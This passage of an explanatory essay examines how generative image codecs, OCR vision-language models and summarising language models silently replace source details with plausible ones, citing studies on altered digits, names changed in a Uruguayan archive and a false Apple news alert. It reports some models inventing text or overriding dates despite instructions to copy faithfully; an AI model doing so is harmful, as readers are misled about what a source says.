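On 19 of the 20 photographs, at least one HiFiC setting ranked first or second. The exception contained a lot of small text, and on it the two BPG versions ranked first and second, while HiFiC's three settings ranked fourth, sixth and eighth. It was also the only photograph on which HiFiC's low setting ranked below the version without the discriminator. One photograph is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the training loss. Realistic strokes in slightly wrong places don't matter to someone looking at a lawn, but in text they make different letters.

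Mentzer and colleagues list two known failures of HiFiC: faces that are small relative to the image, and small text. At the low setting, the faces can come out covered in fine noise. They write that the text looks as if someone had typeset it in another script. A reader would notice that but not a wrong digit in the right typeface. Researchers have since found digits that HiFiC and later codecs altered.

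The paper ends by warning that the generator could in theory produce an image very different from the source. Mentzer and colleagues say that this is true of any lossy codec but matters more for theirs, because they trained it to look realistic. They call HiFiC "not suitable for sensitive image contents" and give medical images and important documents as examples. Someone who receives only the decoded picture does not see this warning, just as someone who receives only a scan does not see Xerox's notice in the copier settings.

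### Why a realistic decoder has to invent

HiFiC invents detail partly because of a limit that better engineering could not remove. Blau and Michaeli (2019) proved in *Rethinking Lossy Compression* that once a codec has too few bits, realism conflicts with accuracy. Distortion measures how far each reconstruction is from its own source, whereas realism, which they call perceptual quality, is a property of the whole collection of reconstructions. Realism is perfect if the collection has exactly the same statistics as the collection of sources, so that nobody could tell which was which. For example, a decoder that ignored the file and displayed a random real photograph would have perfect realism but very high distortion.

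The smallest example is an image with a single pixel, which is black (0) or white (1) with equal chance. Suppose the encoder sends no bits. If the decoder always displays a value g, its mean squared error is ½g² + ½(1 − g)². The error is lowest, at 0.25, when g = 0.5, a mid-grey. But no source image is grey, so anyone can see that the picture is not real.

A decoder whose pictures have to look real can display only black or white, each half of the time. It has no information about the source, so its error is 0 half of the time and 1 the other half. Its mean squared error is 0.5, twice that of the grey pixel. A decoder that always displayed black would have the same mean squared error, and each of its pictures would look real on its own. But a collection of them would contain no white pixels, so the decoder would not meet Blau and Michaeli's definition.

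A realistic decoder makes more errors even when neither decoder can display grey. Suppose that one pixel in ten is white and that both decoders have to choose between black and white. The more accurate decoder displays black every time, which removes all the rare white pixels but is wrong for only 10 per cent of pixels. The realistic decoder displays white one time in ten, which keeps white at its proper frequency, but it has no information about which pixels should be white. It displays black in place of white for 9 per cent of pixels and white in place of black for another 9 per cent, so it is wrong for 18 per cent.

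### How much accuracy realism costs

Blau and Michaeli also proved that, at any bit rate, a codec can have perfect realism with at most twice the lowest possible mean squared error. The proof starts with the most accurate codec for that rate, whose decoder displays the average of all the sources that could have led to the code it received. It then replaces that average with one of those sources, picked at random according to how likely each one is, and leaves the encoder and the file unchanged. The new pictures have the statistics of real sources because each one is drawn from the real sources that fit the code.

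To find the error, call the average m. The true source and the randomly picked source differ from m by independent amounts, so the mean squared distance between them is the sum of their mean squared distances from m. Each of these equals the original decoder's error, so the total is twice that error.

The limit of two holds for squared error, when the decoder can make random choices and realism is defined as an exact match of statistics. Blau and Michaeli show that realism also conflicts to some degree with nearly every other measure of how closely a picture matches its source, so using LPIPS does not avoid the conflict. They do not give a limit of two for those measures.

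Whether realism doubles the error depends on which statistics of the output have to match the source. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *On Perceptual Lossy Compression*, proved that the error exactly doubles for a source that produces independent values with unchanging statistics. Chen and Khisti (2026), in *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory*, explain how this fits with the earlier result. The error exactly doubles if whole sequences of values have to look real and the encoder and decoder share no random numbers. If only the statistics of the individual values have to match, the increase can be much smaller. By one of their formulas, for values that follow a bell curve, realism doubles the error when no bits are sent but adds only about 7 per cent at one bit per value. A codec with enough bits therefore needs to invent much less detail, which fits the finding that adversarial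 training stops helping at higher rates.

These results are about average squared error and do not limit how many digits or faces a codec may change. HiFiC was also less accurate than a codec with its degree of realism could be. A 2022 codec by Agustsson and colleagues equalled or beat its realism with roughly a fifth less squared error. Better design can therefore reduce unnecessary invention, but the theory implies that some invention will remain as long as the file does not specify every detail and the picture has to look real.

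### Harmless and harmful invention

Blau and Michaeli's experiment shows an extreme case of invention. They trained 98 small codecs on images of handwritten digits, with different balances between file size, accuracy and realism. The smallest files had two bits, which allow only four codes for ten digits. At that size, codecs that minimised squared error produced four unclear shapes. Codecs also trained for realism produced clean, varied handwriting, but most of the digits no longer matched the source. In the terms used for the Xerox scans, these are silent symbol substitutions.

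The same process is harmless in a photograph of a lawn. A useful test is whether another real example of the same kind would serve the viewer equally well. Different blades of grass or pieces of gravel nearly always would, but a different digit or another person's face would not. The answer can depend on the viewer, since gravel that is irrelevant in a holiday photograph may matter to an investigator looking for tyre marks.

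Qiu, Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein Distortion*, expressed part of this distinction as a formula. Their measure compares the statistics of a region around each point, and a parameter sets the region's width. Every pixel has to match when the width is zero, but any sample of the same texture counts as correct when it is very large. They tested the measure by adjusting random pixels until the difference from a photograph of pebbles, by this measure, was small. At a medium width, a viewer could still match each pebble with one in the original, although its size, shape and markings had changed. At a very large width, the pebbles were entirely new.

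It is hard to decide which parts of an image must be exact. In another test, Qiu and colleagues required exact pixels only in the parts of a photograph that attract people's attention, and allowed more freedom further away. In one picture, the foul lines of a sports field came out in the wrong place. They attribute this to the neural network they used, which is known to have difficulty with long straight lines. They add that such errors can be quite hard to spot when looking at the main subject. Attention is an unreliable guide to what matters, because people may overlook details such as a foul line, which can decide a game, or a date in the corner of a photograph.

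The 2018 codec had an optional mode that let the user choose which regions to store in detail. It generated the rest from a map with labels such as "street" and "tree". Agustsson and colleagues suggested using it for video calls, with the people preserved and the background made up. This works when someone knows in advance which parts of a picture matter, but people archiving a picture often don't know that.

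The 2022 codec lets the person who opens the file choose how much detail the decoder invents. Its designers were responding to what they call a common criticism of generative codecs, that viewers cannot tell which details were in the original. The decoder has a realism setting, and at zero it adds little or no detail. In one example, the same 2,345-byte file gives either a soft picture or a much sharper one with about 29 per cent more squared error. Viewers can switch between the two to get some idea of which details the decoder made up, because those details fade at the low setting. People reading the Xerox files had no such check. But the setting helps only people who have the compressed file and a reason to doubt the picture.

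Many newer codecs build on diffusion models, image generators that start from noise and remove it to produce a picture. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Preserve to Compress*, write that as such models improve, realism becomes easier to achieve and the main challenge is fidelity, meaning that the added details should belong to the source and not just look plausible. They trace part of the problem to the compact image format that these codecs inherit from the generators. It was designed for creating new pictures and can lose details of the source before compression begins. Their codec keeps more of those details and needs on average 53 per cent fewer bits than *StableCodec* for the same score on LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity. That is a large saving, but LPIPS does not test whether a number in the picture has changed.

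## Digits, signs and objects changed by learned codecs

In *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*, Hofer and Böhme (2024) tested whether learned codecs change numbers, signs and other meaningful details. They compressed images from three standard test collections with five codecs and inspected the results for 552 images by eye, using maps of the pixel differences when needed. All five codecs had changed the meaning of some details. They then focused on the two codecs whose pictures looked most authentic: HiFiC, which is trained to produce realistic images, and CDC, whose decoder is a diffusion model.

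One of the photographs contains the number 2264-7668, in a section covering about 0.4 per cent of the picture. HiFiC rebuilt it as 2254-7664. Two of the eight digits are wrong, but all eight are easy to read, and Google's text recognition software returned the same wrong number. In a JPEG of nearly the same size (158 kilobytes, against 159 for HiFiC), the digits are visibly damaged and hard to read, so few people would rely on them. HiFiC's file used 0.46 bits per pixel, more than the average for its high setting in its designers' own test, so extreme compression does not explain the error.

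HiFiC's decoder draws strokes that fit the code and look real. More than one digit may meet both conditions, so the decoder could draw the wrong one. It has no dictionary of shapes, unlike the Xerox scanners, which changed digits by picking the wrong entry from theirs.

### Miscompression and its types

Hofer and Böhme call such an error a miscompression, meaning a difference in meaning between an image, or a detail of it, and its reconstruction after neural compression. A detail counts as miscompressed if a person would describe the two versions differently in words. Invented grass does not count under this test, and they excluded the altered textures they saw because none changed what the picture meant.

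They sort miscompressions by what happened to the image:

- **Amplitude:** a detail becomes fainter or, more rarely, stronger. In one picture a car's brake lights went out, so a viewer could no longer tell that the car was braking.
- **Geometry:** a detail shifts, turns or loses its outline. A leaf in the foreground of another picture came out looking like a crack in the floor.
- **Shape:** the contours change. The arrows on a set of traffic lights became plain round lights, and a green round light usually lets drivers go in any direction.

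Many real cases combine these types. Hofer and Böhme add a yes-or-no flag for symbols, which for them include letters, digits, road signs, watch hands, logos, tattoos and religious jewellery. A tiny error in a symbol can change its meaning, as when the 8 on a camera lens became a 6. The leaf is not flagged as a symbol, and mistaking it for a crack probably harms nobody.

Some miscompressions remove things, much as a summary can omit them. One reconstruction of a park left out the people, and one of a church tower left out the cross.

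The errors were mostly in small details, and were less common in pictures of a single large object against a plain background. As an example of how much small details can matter, Hofer and Böhme note that police identified a suspect in the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing from a bystander's phone photograph in which the relevant part covered 0.2 per cent of the pixels. They also noticed that CDC tended to destroy text visibly, which they consider the safer failure.

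The study shows that miscompressions occur in several codecs at ordinary settings, but Hofer and Böhme did not count how many of the 552 images contained one. They describe labelling a larger collection as the next step. Their definition of a miscompression depends on the observer, because someone who does not know what a symbol means may describe the original and compressed images in the same way.

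### Measuring changes to text

The closest thing to a measured error rate for text comes from tests of autoencoders, a related kind of program. An autoencoder has an encoder that turns a picture into a smaller grid of numbers and a decoder that turns the grid back into a picture. Image generators such as FLUX and Qwen-Image mostly work on this grid rather than directly on pixels. The *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) tested 23 autoencoders on about 3,000 small sections of document pages in English and Chinese.

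The test runs the same text recognition program on the original and on the reconstruction. It counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, divides that number by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from 1. If "orange" comes back as "orango", one of six letters has changed and the score is 0.83. Comparing the two texts with each other, rather than with a correct transcript, largely cancels out the program's own errors, such as confusing "rn" with "m".

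The best autoencoder, one of Qwen's own, scored 0.962, which means about four edits per hundred characters. FLUX.2-dev scored 0.954, the older Qwen-Image autoencoder 0.907, and the weakest ones below 0.1. The test used deliberately tiny text, with English characters about ten pixels across. Unreadable smudges and crisp wrong letters count equally as errors, and so do some differences in spacing. The rate of silent substitutions is therefore probably lower than the total error rate, but it can't be calculated from these figures. These autoencoders are also not file codecs, because they don't pack their numbers into a small file.

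Codec designers often use measures that could not reveal such errors. *StableCodec* sets aside pixel comparisons as unsuitable for very small files and relies mainly on three other scores. Two of them, FID and KID, compare the overall statistics of the reconstructions with those of the originals. Changing a few sixes to eights would barely affect either score, as long as the eights looked real.

### JPEG AI

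JPEG AI, from the committee behind the ordinary JPEG format, is the learned codec with the best chance of wide use. It is the first international standard for a codec whose main parts are all learned from data. ISO (2025) published the core of the standard in September 2025, and ISO (2026) followed with the file format in April 2026. The JPEG committee says JPEG AI files are about 30 per cent smaller than those made with the best conventional standards at the same visual quality. Its target uses include visual surveillance and autonomous vehicles. Hofer and Böhme had argued that neural compression was not ready for either, because saving bandwidth does not justify the risk of wrongful convictions or fatal accidents.

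Unlike HiFiC, JPEG AI is trained without a discriminator. Its training loss, described in *Artifact Filtering versus Artifact-Compensated Training in JPEG to JPEG AI Recompression* (Podtsepko, Kim and colleagues, 2026), combines file size with measures of distortion, so training does not reward the decoder for inventing realistic detail. One would therefore expect more blur and fewer crisp wrong digits. JPEG AI may still produce miscompressions, since three of the five codecs in which Hofer and Böhme found them also had no generative decoder.

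The largest search for errors in JPEG AI used versions that predate the final standard. In *JPEG AI Image Compression Visual Artifacts*, Tsereh, Mirgaleev and colleagues (2024) compressed about 350,000 photographs with JPEG AI and with a conventional codec, and looked for places where JPEG AI did noticeably worse. They collected 46,440 such places, of which 26,963 (58 per cent) involved text. Most of the 46,440 came from the setting that produces the smallest files.

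These figures are not a character error rate. To confirm a text error, Tsereh and colleagues showed crowd workers the two compressed versions, without the original, and asked in which one the text was more distorted. One vote out of three was enough to confirm an error. The workers could identify a smeared word this way, but they could not recognise a wrong digit that was perfectly drawn. The collection therefore contains many visible errors but would miss nearly all those that leave the text looking normal.

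The committee's overview describes a demonstration of JPEG AI on a Huawei Mate50 Pro phone but names no product on sale that uses the format. Pinheiro reports in *JPEG Column* that in July 2026 the committee was still testing JPEG AI on different kinds of hardware and had just begun a systematic evaluation with a new set of images. In November 2026 Podtsepko and colleagues wrote that the vast majority of images still use the 1992 JPEG format. Image generators already use learned autoencoders, and a photograph uploaded for editing usually passes through one.

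Podtsepko and colleagues see JPEG AI as the main candidate for long-term storage, with services converting their existing JPEG files to it. They found that the normal version preserves the blocks and smears of an old JPEG as if they were part of the picture. They then retrained it to produce a cleaner image from a damaged one, which also made the files 10.9 to 12.9 per cent smaller. This improves holiday photographs, but in a picture with small print, readers need the smears to know that a digit is doubtful.

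### Codecs that vary how much they invent

*CADC* (2026) sorts generative codecs into three families. Some, such as HiFiC, use adversarial training. Others use vector quantisation, in which the file refers to entries in a learned list of image features. The most recent use diffusion models. In all three, designers have to decide how much detail the decoder may invent.

Aczel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Conditional Hallucinations for Image Compression*, let the content of the image decide. They collected 5,408 choices between a picture from a codec trained only for accuracy and one from a codec trained for realism as well. People tended to prefer the accurate codec for text, small faces and straight lines, and the realistic one for grass, skin and cloth. Aczel and Wattenhofer trained a model to predict this preference as a number, w, and used it to train a new codec, ConHa:

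```
loss = λ · bits + MSE + β · w · (LPIPS − log D)
```

The loss has nearly the same terms as HiFiC's, but w now controls the part that rewards realism. When w is close to zero, as it should be for a page of text, the loss depends only on file size and squared error, and the decoder learns to leave uncertain strokes blurred. When w is high, the decoder learns to fill in texture. After training, it makes this distinction from the content alone, so it can treat a shirt and the lettering on it differently.

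In a study with 40 participants and 32 photographs, ConHa ranked above HiFiC at all three file sizes. A version with the same w for every image did about as well as HiFiC, which suggests the benefit came from adjusting w to the content. For text, ConHa in effect replaces errors that go unnoticed with visible ones. But it was trained for what people like to look at, and the study did not check whether any digits were right.

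Other designers are working at file sizes so small that the decoder has to invent detail. *SDGIC* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) works below about 0.05 bits per pixel. It keeps the decoder closer to the source by sending a short caption, a heavily compressed copy of the picture and extra data about what these two don't specify. In *Exploiting Semantic and Pixel Representations for Ultra-Low Bitrate Image Compression* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the decoder first makes a coarse picture that keeps the main structures, then uses it to guide a diffusion model.

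Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates*, tested codecs at bitrates close to zero. When they pushed several existing codecs below their normal range, the pictures contained deformed objects and impossible scenes. Their own codec still produces a natural-looking picture of 256 by 256 pixels from a 16-bit file. There are only 65,536 possible 16-bit files, so most of each picture has to come from the decoder's prior and from random noise. With different noise, the same file could produce a different object or layout.

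Zhang and colleagues had an AI model grade the pictures on scales up to 100. As the files shrank, the scores for recognisable content stayed between 86.7 and 87.2, and those for natural appearance stayed between 69.2 and 70.7, but the scores for agreement with the source fell from 61.5 to 17.2. A viewer therefore can't tell from the quality of such a picture how much of it matches the source.

This codec compresses features from a network that is good at recognising what a picture shows. Two earlier autoencoders of the same general design scored only 0.04 and 0.05 on Qwen's text test. A system can evidently preserve the look of a scene while losing nearly all the writing in it.

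### Finding and preventing miscompressions

The best time to look for a miscompression is during encoding, while the encoder still has the source. Hofer and Böhme suggest that the encoder check its result and use more bits wherever a detail has changed. For text, it could run recognition software before and after compression and compare the results. This would have caught the change from 2264-7668 to 2254-7664, but it will not help with writing too small for the recognition software to read in the source.

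Other objects are harder to check. Hofer and Böhme asked ChatGPT to describe sections of a picture before and after compression. It described the original church tower as a steeple "with a cross at the top" and the reconstruction as a church steeple or spire, with no mention of a cross, so comparing the descriptions exposed the change. A watch displayed the time in the original but looked switched off in the reconstruction. ChatGPT's descriptions of the two did not differ. Newer models may well do better, but a general description leaves out some details, and any of those could be the one that changed. Hofer and Böhme expected software that looks for particular kinds of object to work better.

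JPEG AI already lets an encoder store chosen regions more precisely, but at a fixed file size, using more bits for text leaves fewer for the rest of the picture. *TextBoost* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on street photographs and found that it made text easier to recognise but noticeably worsened the picture as a whole.

TextBoost sends the words themselves. The encoder reads the small text in the source and stores the characters and their positions, which takes very little space. The decoder draws the characters as a guide image and blends it with its reconstruction. At about 0.033 bits per pixel, TextBoost scored 0.40 for finding text, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.25 for the best existing codec. Most small text is still lost at such rates. The method could also introduce silent errors, because if the encoder misreads a 6 as an 8, the guide image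 will contain a clean 8.

An encoder that cannot prevent miscompressions can at least warn people about them. Hofer and Böhme propose recording the use of a neural codec in the file's metadata, where journalists and investigators can find it, or displaying an icon or watermark. Kriesel asked Xerox for a similar warning on every scan. The metadata record could fit in JPEG Trust, a family of standards for recording where an image came from and who has rights to it. Pinheiro reports that the committee completed a second edition of the standard's core part in July 2026, while the part on invisible watermarks was still a draft. A warning about the whole image casts the same doubt on every detail, including the many that are correct.

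Investigators may also receive images without labels, and JPEG AI can cause some of their existing tools to flag genuine photographs as fake. Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues (2024), in *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?*, tested nine detectors of AI-generated images on genuine photographs. Before compression, the detectors wrongly flagged between 0 and 30 per cent of the photographs, depending on the detector. After JPEG AI compression to 0.12 bits per pixel, the range was 16 to 99 per cent. At 1 bit per pixel, five of the nine were back below 10 per cent, but one still flagged 97 per cent. Tools that locate pasted-in parts of a picture also became less reliable.

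In *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images*, Bergmann, Brand and Riess (2025) developed three tests to deal with this problem. The first compares the fine noise in the red, green and blue parts of the image, which is more alike after JPEG AI compression because the codec stores colour at reduced resolution. The second compresses the image again and measures how much it changes, because an image that has already been through JPEG AI changes less. The third looks for traces of rounding, which distinguish a compressed photograph from an AI-generated picture.

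These tests show how software processed an image, but they do not locate false details. Hofer and Böhme list as an open question whether anyone can find miscompressions without the original. Errors like the altered number are as hard to find as those in the Xerox scans, because the compressed file may be compatible with both a 6 and a 5.

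## Do language models replace unlikely facts with likely ones?

HiFiC's decoder fills in details that the file doesn't specify with whatever its prior makes likely. A language model's weights also act as a prior, about words and facts instead of textures. If this prior works the same way when a model restates a text, the model should make more errors when the source contains something improbable, and those errors should tend towards what is usually true.

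A context-memory conflict is a disagreement between what a model has learned and what its input contains. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) notes that experiments on these conflicts have given very different results. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues swapped a name in the supplied passage and found that models still gave the remembered answer 47 per cent of the time. In 2024 Xie and colleagues found that models followed the passage 96 per cent of the time. *Three Regimes* attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence, because Xie and colleagues used fluent passages that supported the false answer. A passage with only one name swapped may still be full of details that point to the original name.

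*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) found that conflicts between the input and a model's stored knowledge have little effect on tasks that need little of that knowledge, but substantially reduce performance on tasks that need a lot. The input can also override stored knowledge. In another result that *Three Regimes* cites, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2 per cent on tasks that call for stored knowledge, but 33.7 per cent when the prompt contained a plausible contradiction. Restating a text needs little stored knowledge, so on this account a model should rarely override its source.

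### True, altered and invented facts

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*. They stored facts about Czech and Slovak topics as a subject, a relation and an object. They then made a counterfactual version by swapping names, places or dates for others of the same type, and a fictional version by using invented names.

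Nine open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, then turned sets of one to nine facts into a sentence or two. They wrote in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a minority language with about 25,000 speakers. Their instructions were to use only the facts given, include all of them and keep every number and date unchanged.

In the clearest override, Meta's Llama 4 Scout was given an input that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, and it wrote 1620, the correct year. When given 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, the same model rejected the date because Kryl had not yet been born. A reader would notice the rejection, but the change to 1620 is a silent error. Only a comparison with the source would reveal it, because a reader who looked up the battle would also find 1620. Most sources are right about well-known dates, so corrections like this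 would often be harmless. They do harm when a source reports something surprising and true, as news stories and research papers often do.

Overrides must have been rare, however, because altering the facts hardly changed the scores. An AI judge rated the faithfulness of each text from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.49 for true facts, 4.46 for fictional ones and 4.44 for counterfactual ones. The number of facts and the language mattered more. The average fell from 4.53 for a single fact to 4.36 for four or more, and the small models scored 4.70 in English but 1.43 in Upper Sorbian.

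One objection is that the models may not have known the true facts, and so had nothing to replace the false ones with. Kochelka and colleagues had chosen local facts that models are less likely to know. When they asked the models to label each input as true, counterfactual or fictional, even the best was right only 54 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. But the large models scored almost the same on inputs they had themselves labelled counterfactual (4.92) as on those they had labelled true (4.94). Only the small models showed a wide gap, of 3.44 against 3.88, and part of it came from outputs that were in the wrong language or copied the input format, which has little to do with remembered facts.

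### How the judge changed the result

Kochelka and colleagues scored 648 outputs by hand to help them choose a language model as judge. They used 540 of these to tune the judge's instructions. On the other 108, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave the same score as the human annotators 71 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview. Claude Opus 5 agreed best with the annotators overall but would have cost too much, so they chose Kimi as their main judge.

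With DeepSeek as the judge, the same outputs show a counterfactual penalty of 0.177, 3.6 times as large as with Kimi. The judges differed even more about particular errors. Where large models had labelled their input true, Kimi found unsupported information in 0.6 per cent of the outputs and DeepSeek in 3.2 per cent. Where they had labelled it counterfactual, the figures were 0.7 per cent for Kimi and 10.7 per cent for DeepSeek. Anyone relying on DeepSeek alone would have concluded that large models often add material when they label a false input counterfactual.

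DeepSeek seems to have marked some outputs down because their facts were odd. When the researchers told it which inputs were counterfactual, its scores for those outputs rose by 0.25, while those for true inputs barely changed. This is probably not the whole explanation. In a separate check, DeepSeek labelled 45 per cent of the counterfactual sentences as factual, and it scored those it labelled counterfactual almost as highly as the rest. *Task Matters* also warns that a judge's stored knowledge can bias its scores.

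Kimi's scores were also biased. They exceeded the human scores by 0.35 points for true facts but only 0.16 for counterfactual ones, a difference about four times the measured penalty. The hand-scored sample contained an unusually large share of poor outputs, so one can't simply subtract this bias, but the real penalty could well be zero.

The study did not test long summaries. Its models had to include every fact, whereas a model summarising a long report has to select, merge and shorten, which may give the prior more influence. The study also tested no closed models, such as GPT or Claude, and ran its nine models with step-by-step reasoning off or set low.

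In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) planted invented facts about fictional characters in very long texts condensed from Balzac's novels and asked models about them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash retrieved 98 per cent of the facts, OpenAI's ChatGPT-5-mini 96 per cent and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku 79 per cent. They chose the facts to fit the story, and none contradicted what the models had learned about the real world, so the misses are not evidence that models replace unlikely facts with likely ones.

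### Reading text from a picture

A model that restates digital text receives the exact characters, and 2013 does not look like 1620. With a scanned page, software first has to work out the characters from an image. Traditional text recognition programs rely mainly on the characters' shapes, but many people now use vision-language models instead. In these, an image encoder turns the page into numerical codes called visual tokens, and a language model writes out the text just as it would write a summary.

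A calculation with invented numbers shows how a prior for common words can override clear print. Suppose a page contains the misprint "prbolem", and the image fits that string 50 times better than it fits "problem". If "problem" is a million times more common in ordinary text, the two factors together favour "problem" by 20,000 to 1. Blur strengthens the effect because it makes the two strings harder to tell apart. A random string such as "xkpmewqi" is less vulnerable, because no common word comes close to fitting the image. Vision-language models do not perform this calculation explicitly, but their errors often follow the same pattern.

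Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, altered about 5 per cent of the characters in 1,455 single-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean. They scrambled the letters of some words, replaced letters with similar-looking ones in others, and turned others into random strings. The print was sharp throughout, so a careful person could have copied every word. They tested 15 systems, and these are some of the results for scrambled English words:

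| System | Type | Scrambled words read wrongly | Share of these errors that restored the original word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | traditional | 0.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | general vision-language model | 0.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | general vision-language model | 3.0% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | general vision-language model | 3.4% | 24% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | vision-language model for documents | 4.8% | 59% |

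Multiplying the last two columns shows that olmOCR overrode roughly 2.8 per cent of scrambled words and GPT-5.4-mini roughly 0.8 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash did as well as the traditional program, so vision-language models can evidently avoid the error. Size alone does not seem to help, since a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters lost about as much accuracy on altered text as one with 4 billion.

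In another test, Lee and colleagues highlighted one altered word on each of 500 pages and asked a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to read it. The model restored the original word in 4.9 per cent of cases when the letters were scrambled and 6.0 per cent when they were replaced with lookalikes, but never when the word was replaced with a random string. It restored scrambled words of four to six letters most often, in 8 to 10 per cent of cases, and never restored words of eight letters or more. In almost all the cases where it restored the original, its internal states for the altered and original words were very similar, although it gave the altered word's part of the image more weight than usual.

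A prompt telling two of the models to copy everything exactly, without correcting anything, reduced the extra errors by roughly 30 to 50 per cent. It also made both models slightly less accurate on clean pages.

### More compression, more guessing

The nearest equivalent of a codec is DeepSeek-OCR, a vision-language model designed to store a page of text in as few visual tokens as possible. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, ran it on 112 pages of English, on the same pages with absurd words substituted for some of the real ones, and on pages of random letters. "Tiny" mode compresses the page most and "base" least:

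| Text on the page | Precision, tiny | Precision, small | Precision, base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 88.0% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| English with absurd words | 76.8% | 91.6% | 97.3% |
| Random letters | 19.8% | 42.1% | 61.7% |

Absurd words lowered the score by 11 points at the strongest compression and by less than one at the weakest. In one sentence, "Squeaker" became "Square". With scrambled letters, "ayreadl" correctly came out as "already", but "eepetadr" came out as "expected" instead of "repeated". As with HiFiC, the prior contributes more when the compressed version contains less information.

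Liang and colleagues go too far when they conclude from the random letters that most of the model's accuracy in compressed modes is hallucination. Random letters contain more information than the same number of letters of English, so any system with a fixed number of visual tokens would probably do worse on them. Compression works by using a prior to save space, and on ordinary pages the model's guesses are mostly right. But users can't tell which words it read and which it guessed. A traditional program, PaddleOCR-v5, fell only from 94.4 to 89.5 per cent on random letters.

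Two other experiments point to the prior more directly. In *LinguDistill* (2026), a vision-language model with strengthened language ability read the nonsense string "PEAEC" as "peace", while a version with a weaker language prior read it correctly. On receipts, the strengthened model sometimes returned a real figure from the wrong place, such as a subtotal of 13.40 instead of the total of 14.20. *When VLMs Trust Context* (2026) found that models copied text in everyday scenes more accurately when a grey mask hid the surroundings, even though the text's pixels had not changed.

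### Names and countries changed in an archive

Tests on altered pages show that models can override the text in front of them, but few real documents contain scrambled words. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) used 175 real pages from the archives of Uruguay's 1973–1985 military dictatorship. The pages are black-and-white scans of microfilm, many in poor condition. People use the archive to investigate human rights abuses.

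The vision-language models did better on the usual measure, character error rate. The best had a median of 1.7 per cent, compared with 5.7 per cent for the best traditional program. But some replaced one person's name with another's, or one country with another, mostly where the print was clearly legible. They also added names to lists. In unreadable patches, most models wrote plausible words, although their instructions were to mark such text as illegible and invent nothing. Different models wrote different words for the same patch, so the words can hardly have come from the image.

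These silent errors are the closest modern equivalent of the Xerox scanners' errors. Gardella and colleagues did not count the substitutions, so how often they occur is unknown. The character error rate is little help, because a wrong name barely changes it.

In *Seeing is Believing?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models on identity cards, receipts and similar documents with some characters obscured. The models had to read what a person could still make out and leave the rest blank. On the obscured characters, GPT-4o scored 36 out of 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 35 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 34. All three models are now old. A much smaller model that the researchers trained to leave blanks scored 61, so some of the guessing depends on how a model is trained.

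There is less evidence about digits. Lee and colleagues altered only words, but they also tested how well systems read product codes, which mix letters and digits, in 150 real business documents. Vision-language models that read the page directly had a median score of 69 per cent. The median was 94 per cent when a separate recognition program read the page first and a language model then picked out the codes. Product codes have no familiar spelling that a model could restore, so most of these errors were probably plain misreadings.

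### How far the mechanism is shared

A plausible wrong word does not prove that the model's prior produced it. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, scrambled characters in Ancient Greek and Arabic texts. Error rates rose by 11 to 42 percentage points in five vision-language models, but by only 3 to 6 points in two traditional programs. The researchers caution that the models may simply be bad at reading unfamiliar sequences of characters.

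They therefore compared the probabilities that three of the models assigned to their Greek output with and without the image. For olmOCR, incorrect words that were real Greek stayed relatively probable without the image, as expected if they came from the model's prior. For Qwen3-VL-8B, such words depended on the image more than ordinary misreadings did, which suggests that something on the page triggered them.

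The case for a shared mechanism is therefore strong for text recognition, at least in some models, but weak for restating digital text. The likely reason is that a blurred or heavily compressed page leaves many characters uncertain, as a small HiFiC file leaves the grass uncertain, whereas a digital text specifies every character. The clearly printed names that changed in the Uruguayan archive fit this explanation least well, unless the image encoder had already lost some of their detail. The Xerox encoder had no prior about language, so its errors had a different cause, although their effect was similar.

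People often ask chatbots to summarise scanned documents, so the model has to both read the page and summarise it. If it misreads a name, the summary can match what the model read and still be wrong about the source.

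## Summaries of news and web pages in products people use

Many people now read AI summaries they didn't ask for, on a phone's lock screen or above search results. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that an average of 20 per cent of respondents across nine countries had seen a bullet-point AI summary of the news in the previous week.

Error counts for these products are harder to interpret than those from laboratory tests, where a researcher gives the model its source. A chatbot or search engine usually has to find the source first, and it may faithfully summarise a page that is wrong or years out of date. Notification summaries are the simplest case, because the source is already on the phone.

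### Apple's notification summaries

Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features on recent iPhones, groups and shortens notifications. In December 2024, the week the features launched in the UK, it condensed several BBC News alerts into one that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione was in custody in Pennsylvania, charged with murdering the healthcare executive Brian Thompson. The BBC had published no such story, and reported that it had complained to Apple. Mediaite's *Apple Takes Heat Over False AI-Generated ‘News’ Alert* points out that the other two items in the alert were correct, so a reader who recognised them had more reason to believe the false one.

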